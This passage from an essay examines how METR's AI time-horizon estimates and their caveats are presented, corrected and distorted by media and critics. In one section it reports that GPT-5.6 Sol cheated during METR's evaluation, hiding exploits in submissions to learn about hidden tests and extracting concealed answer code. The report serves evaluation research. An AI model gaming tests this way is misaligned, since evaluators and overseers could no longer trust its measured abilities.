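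In his January note, by contrast, Kwa lists the limitations and then the conclusions he still stands by, so readers know which claims are safe. He defends the slope of the long-run trend and the estimate that AI will reach month-long tasks around 2030, but not the exact horizon of any model. He also notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. A journalist is more likely to repeat that caveat than a statement that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

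METR toned down at least one of Kwa's caveats. When he first posted the note online, he called the 20% and 80% horizons "kind of fake". On METR's website, the description became "not fully independent estimates from the 50% time horizon". The second wording is more precise, but far fewer readers will recognise it as a warning.

METR published a table of claims that its July 2025 trial of experienced developers did not support, with a short reason beside each. The claims were that AI does not speed up most developers, that it does not speed up people in other fields, that future AI won't help the same developers, and that nobody could get better results from existing tools in the same setting. The slogan "AI makes programmers 19% slower" spread even though METR had disclaimed that generalization in the first row. People who wanted to challenge the slogan could at least link to the table.

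OpenAI included a disclaimer of this kind in its November 2026 report on research acceleration. It told readers not to take its reporting as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, and called its own picture "still partial".

The AI Futures Project explained its forecast only after the misreading had spread. It published a note on *AI 2027* and a January 2026 post, and set new website defaults, but Voss still confused the mode with the median nine months later.

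Explanations do reach writers who look for them. After talking to METR employees and reading their writing, the newsletter writer Derek Thompson described several "major misunderstandings" about the chart. His full list was only for paying subscribers, while anyone can copy the chart for free. The profile *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star also ran, told general readers that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. But in May, four months after Kwa's note, Banyan Hill still described the horizon as an attention span, probably because whoever wrote that hadn't been reading METR's notes.

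### Chart design

METR's page shows both the 50% and the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had already included the 80% figures in the original paper, where they were roughly five times shorter than the 50% figures. Showing both makes it harder to mistake a 50% success rate for dependable performance, and some people use the stricter measure. Naam chose it for his essay, in which Claude Mythos Preview reaches four hours instead of the 16 or more on the 50% chart.

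But the second view adds less information than it seems to, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. According to Kwa, a model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and a β (the steepness of the curve) of 0.8, which gives an 80% horizon of 53 minutes. If better results on the longest tasks changed the fit to six hours and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon would fall to 36 minutes, even if the model did no worse on any task. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". It is a useful reminder that success rates matter, but METR did not design it to be quoted as a result.

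On 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it also posted the notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its chart needs such a notice more than most. Lee compares it with MMLU, a general knowledge test on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so anyone can see that scores have stopped rising. When models outgrow METR's tasks, the dot goes up and the error bar gets longer, so readers can mistake the test's failure for a breakthrough. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* passed on the warning about noise, but people can easily crop a line of text out of a screenshot.

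In April 2026, critics complained that the top of METR's chart cut off the error bar for Claude Opus 4.6, hiding much of the longer, upper part of the bar. A METR researcher replied that comparisons between models were still mostly sound, because the models were tested on the same uncertain tasks, but agreed that METR probably needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

Many people see only the preview that appears when someone pastes a link into a social media post. The publisher supplies the preview's image, title and description. METR used its logo as the image for its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, but made a dedicated image for the November report by Kinniment and colleagues.

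People who don't click through to the report never see an interval that is in its figure but not in the preview image. The title partly makes up for this, since it appears next to the image and includes the words "getting harder to measure". METR could also have put a caveat in the description, which mentions only that the post presents evidence from its evaluations. The title, description and preview image are the only parts METR fully controls on other people's feeds, so they are a good place for the success rate and the range.

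### Withholding a headline number

METR sometimes reports results without a headline estimate. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reported three values for the model's time horizon, without treating any of them as robust. METR (2026) explained that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, which means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had run in the same basic setup.

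An invented example shows how much the treatment can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, of which it honestly passes 40, honestly fails 35 and cheats on 25. If its curve is as steep as the one worked out earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, the horizons would be:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Success rate at 8 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | About 4 hours |
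| Leave them out | 53% | About 10 hours |
| Count them as passes | 65% | About 23 hours |

A user who wants honest work would count cheating as failure, but this could understate the ability of a model that might have solved the task properly anyway. A confidence interval around the result from any one scoring rule wouldn't include the uncertainty about which rule to use, because resampling the tasks doesn't change the rule. METR also thought that its own prompts might affect how often a model cheats.

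METR also disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. This caveat about METR's independence applies to the whole post, but a one-line summary that begins "METR found" would omit it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, showed similar restraint in May 2026, when it wrote that it was "too early to tell" on recent trends in AI's cyber abilities. Saying this can look evasive, but whether progress has just sped up is the hardest thing to judge from a handful of new results, and people have readily taken one high dot on METR's chart for an acceleration.

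METR's general policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. On its page, METR also lists recent models that have no estimate, which in May 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The warning helps keep readers from assuming that the newest dot shows the best model available, a mistake that error bars can't prevent.

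When evaluators hold back an estimate, other people publish their own. After METR would say only "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, a forum post gave a figure of 87 hours, converted from index scores. Todd later did something similar for models that METR hadn't measured. These figures had no published intervals and came from a less reliable method, so readers who wanted a number may have ended up with a worse one. Publishing the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol with an explanation was a sensible compromise, since anyone who wanted a single number at least had to choose it openly.

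### Corrections

METR keeps a dated public log of changes at the bottom of its chart page. By May 2026 it had 17 entries, 15 of which recorded new models. The full entry for 3 March is "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The entry omits the old values and the fact that the horizons of recent models had fallen by up to 20%. METR disclosed all of this in a separate note and listed the correction among its publications in its February 2026 progress report. But readers have to look beyond the log to find out whether a saved figure is still right.

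The correction reached some writers. Lee's April article used the corrected figure of about 12 hours, but it also quoted Becker, speaking from memory in an interview, giving the old figure of 14.5 hours. If a METR employee and a careful journalist could let both figures into one article, people who had saved a screenshot in February had little chance of noticing the change.

METR calls its task suites Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 and keeps the results from both on its page. Readers can therefore work out why two charts disagree if they know which version each chart uses. Printing the version number and date inside the plot would let them check this on any copy. It would also have helped Banyan Hill's subscribers, who were given a figure of "nearly an hour" that was more than a year old.

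Public code and data allow outsiders to make corrections too. ErnestScribbler used METR's code and data to include the uncertainty in the human task times, and found that the confidence intervals for the horizons should be 14% wider. Accounting for humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. That change is as large as many of METR's own adjustments, most of which did not raise the horizons. The post's subtitle states both the finding and its limit: "The doubling time is robust, though the exact time horizons are not".

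### Harder tasks and several measures

When models saturate a test, adding tasks can restore some of its precision, which better wording and tidier charts can't do. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. This is the clearest measured improvement from any of the practices, because METR scored the same model on both suites. But METR was soon calling the enlarged suite nearly saturated, so the improvement didn't last long for newer models.

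Each replacement also costs more than the last. Lee points out that METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so having one person attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. With three successful attempts per task, about the rate in the original suite, 30 such tasks would cost $720,000, not counting failed attempts. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to quit their jobs to take part. METR and Epoch AI tried building a set of longer tasks called MirrorCode, but models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development.

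In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to score philosophical arguments in one of them and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, called the more creative tests a welcome change but said much more work was needed. Kinniment and colleagues also put their robustness checks in a numbered section between the results and the discussion, so readers see them before the interpretation.

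The coverage suggests that this worked better than most caveats. Newsroom America's headline said that gains "Continue on Verifiable Tasks but Lag on Judgment", and Faisal's said that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test". Both headlines included the main limitation, whereas almost nobody put the confidence interval in a headline. This is probably because METR had turned the limitation into a result. An editor can cut a reservation such as "the tasks are tidier than real work" more easily than the news that models did badly at judgement.

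News stories about a caveat can simplify it, as they do other findings. According to the summary of Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. But Newsroom America reported that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. Faisal may have meant other tasks, but his readers could easily conclude that models had failed at all judgement-heavy work. Neither headline gave a success rate for the tasks that models can do.

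Reporting several measures also gives people more numbers to choose from. OpenAI reports success rates by type of task, so an enthusiast can quote the 79% and a sceptic the 25%, though both would have to name the type of task for the number to make sense.

### One result written three ways

The Opus 4.5 estimate shows what these choices do to a single sentence. A bare version would read:

> Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes.

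This omits the interval, the success rate, the restriction to software and the fact that the time is how long humans take. It also sounds accurate to the minute.

A second version keeps the sentence, adds an asterisk, and puts the rest in small type under the chart:

> \* This is the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, at which the success rate is 50%. The 95% confidence interval is 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

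Nothing is missing from the page now, and a critic who checked it would find no fault. The third version puts the limits into the sentence itself:

> Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled human about 5 hours, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 20 hours.

Suppose somebody crops a screenshot to a plot that shows only dots, and somebody else quotes just the main sentence. This is how many of the four caveats their readers would see:

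| Version | Cropped screenshot | One-sentence quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | None | None |
| Footnote under the chart | None | None |
| Limits in the sentence only | None | All four |
| Limits in the sentence, also printed inside the plot | All four | All four |

For anyone who sees a copy, the footnote does no better than the bare number. It mainly protects the publisher.

The third sentence has about 160 characters, so it fits in a post on X with room to add that the estimate is METR's. If someone cuts it off at the comma, the range disappears but the other three caveats stay, because the words "succeeds", "software" and "human" are part of the sentence's grammatical structure. Moving the range forward, to "tasks that take a skilled human between 2 and 20 hours", would keep it from being cut, but readers would then mistake METR's uncertainty about one number for the spread of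 tasks the model can handle. Rounding also helps, because "2 to 20" is easy to remember and doesn't look like a precise measurement.

METR could print the sentence inside the plot, beside the newest dot, and draw the error bar through that dot. There isn't room to do this for dozens of models, but the newest is the one people share. Anyone who redraws the chart would still decide which labels to keep. Naam, for example, says his copy of METR's chart is "edited for readability". A headline writer can also reduce the sentence to "AI does five-hour jobs". Nobody has tested these captions against one another, so the table shows only what a copy would contain, not what its readers would understand.

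### Who should keep the caveats attached

Kwa had just written several pages listing what people got wrong when he told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that he expected the "hype machine" to strip out the caveats whatever METR did.

In the health news trial, though, about a fifth of stories kept a caveat that was in the press release. If the figure is roughly the same for AI, Kwa's prediction holds for about four stories in five, and METR's wording matters for the rest. Those remaining stories justify adding a line when a chart reaches millions of people. Coverage of METR's November reports also kept more caveats than Kwa's prediction would suggest.

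Critics of METR put more of the responsibility on the publisher. Marcus and Davis trace the chart's spread to METR's tweet, which was widely shared and helped the chart reach the Financial Times. Witkin would have led with the messiest half of the tasks, where no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. The critics are right that METR chose the first version most people saw, and that this version left out things METR knew.

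But a different headline figure would also have needed caveats. "AI fails at over 70% of realistic tasks" describes models from early 2025, and sceptics would probably have kept quoting it long after it was out of date, as they did with the 19% slowdown. METR's launch thread also doesn't explain what people later did with properly qualified material. METR had no part in Sequoia's decision to extend the trend to a century of work, so it seems fair to hold Sequoia responsible for the 2037 forecast and METR for the sentence and picture it releases.

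Other people worry that all this hedging could hide a real warning. A minister who reads "5 to 66 hours, software only, half the time, possibly unreliable" may conclude that nobody knows anything and move on. Fox wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* for this kind of reader. He suggests that if a busy policymaker could track only one indicator, it should arguably be this chart. He first gives the key message, that AI's ability to solve complex software tasks without human oversight is growing exponentially, and leaves the nuances for later. His message specifies software tasks, but a policymaker who stopped there wouldn't learn the success rate.

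A caveat doesn't have to weaken a warning, however. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview allows for uncertainty in the measurement and is still alarming. METR could have similarly described Opus 4.6 as "probably at least 5 hours", which was already above the old trend. Even the low end of its estimate for Anthropic would mean that each year brings nearly 16 months of progress at the earlier pace. In discussing that report, Rodriguez gave the range, the limit to easily measured tasks and the redactions, and still said it might be the scariest AI report she had ever read.

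Hedging is more dangerous when a decision depends on a threshold. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI doubled the pace of research progress. That threshold falls in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so a company that wanted to wait could point to the lower half. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, dealt with this by saying that, on her own reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her warning was clear, though readers can dispute her judgement, especially as METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI.
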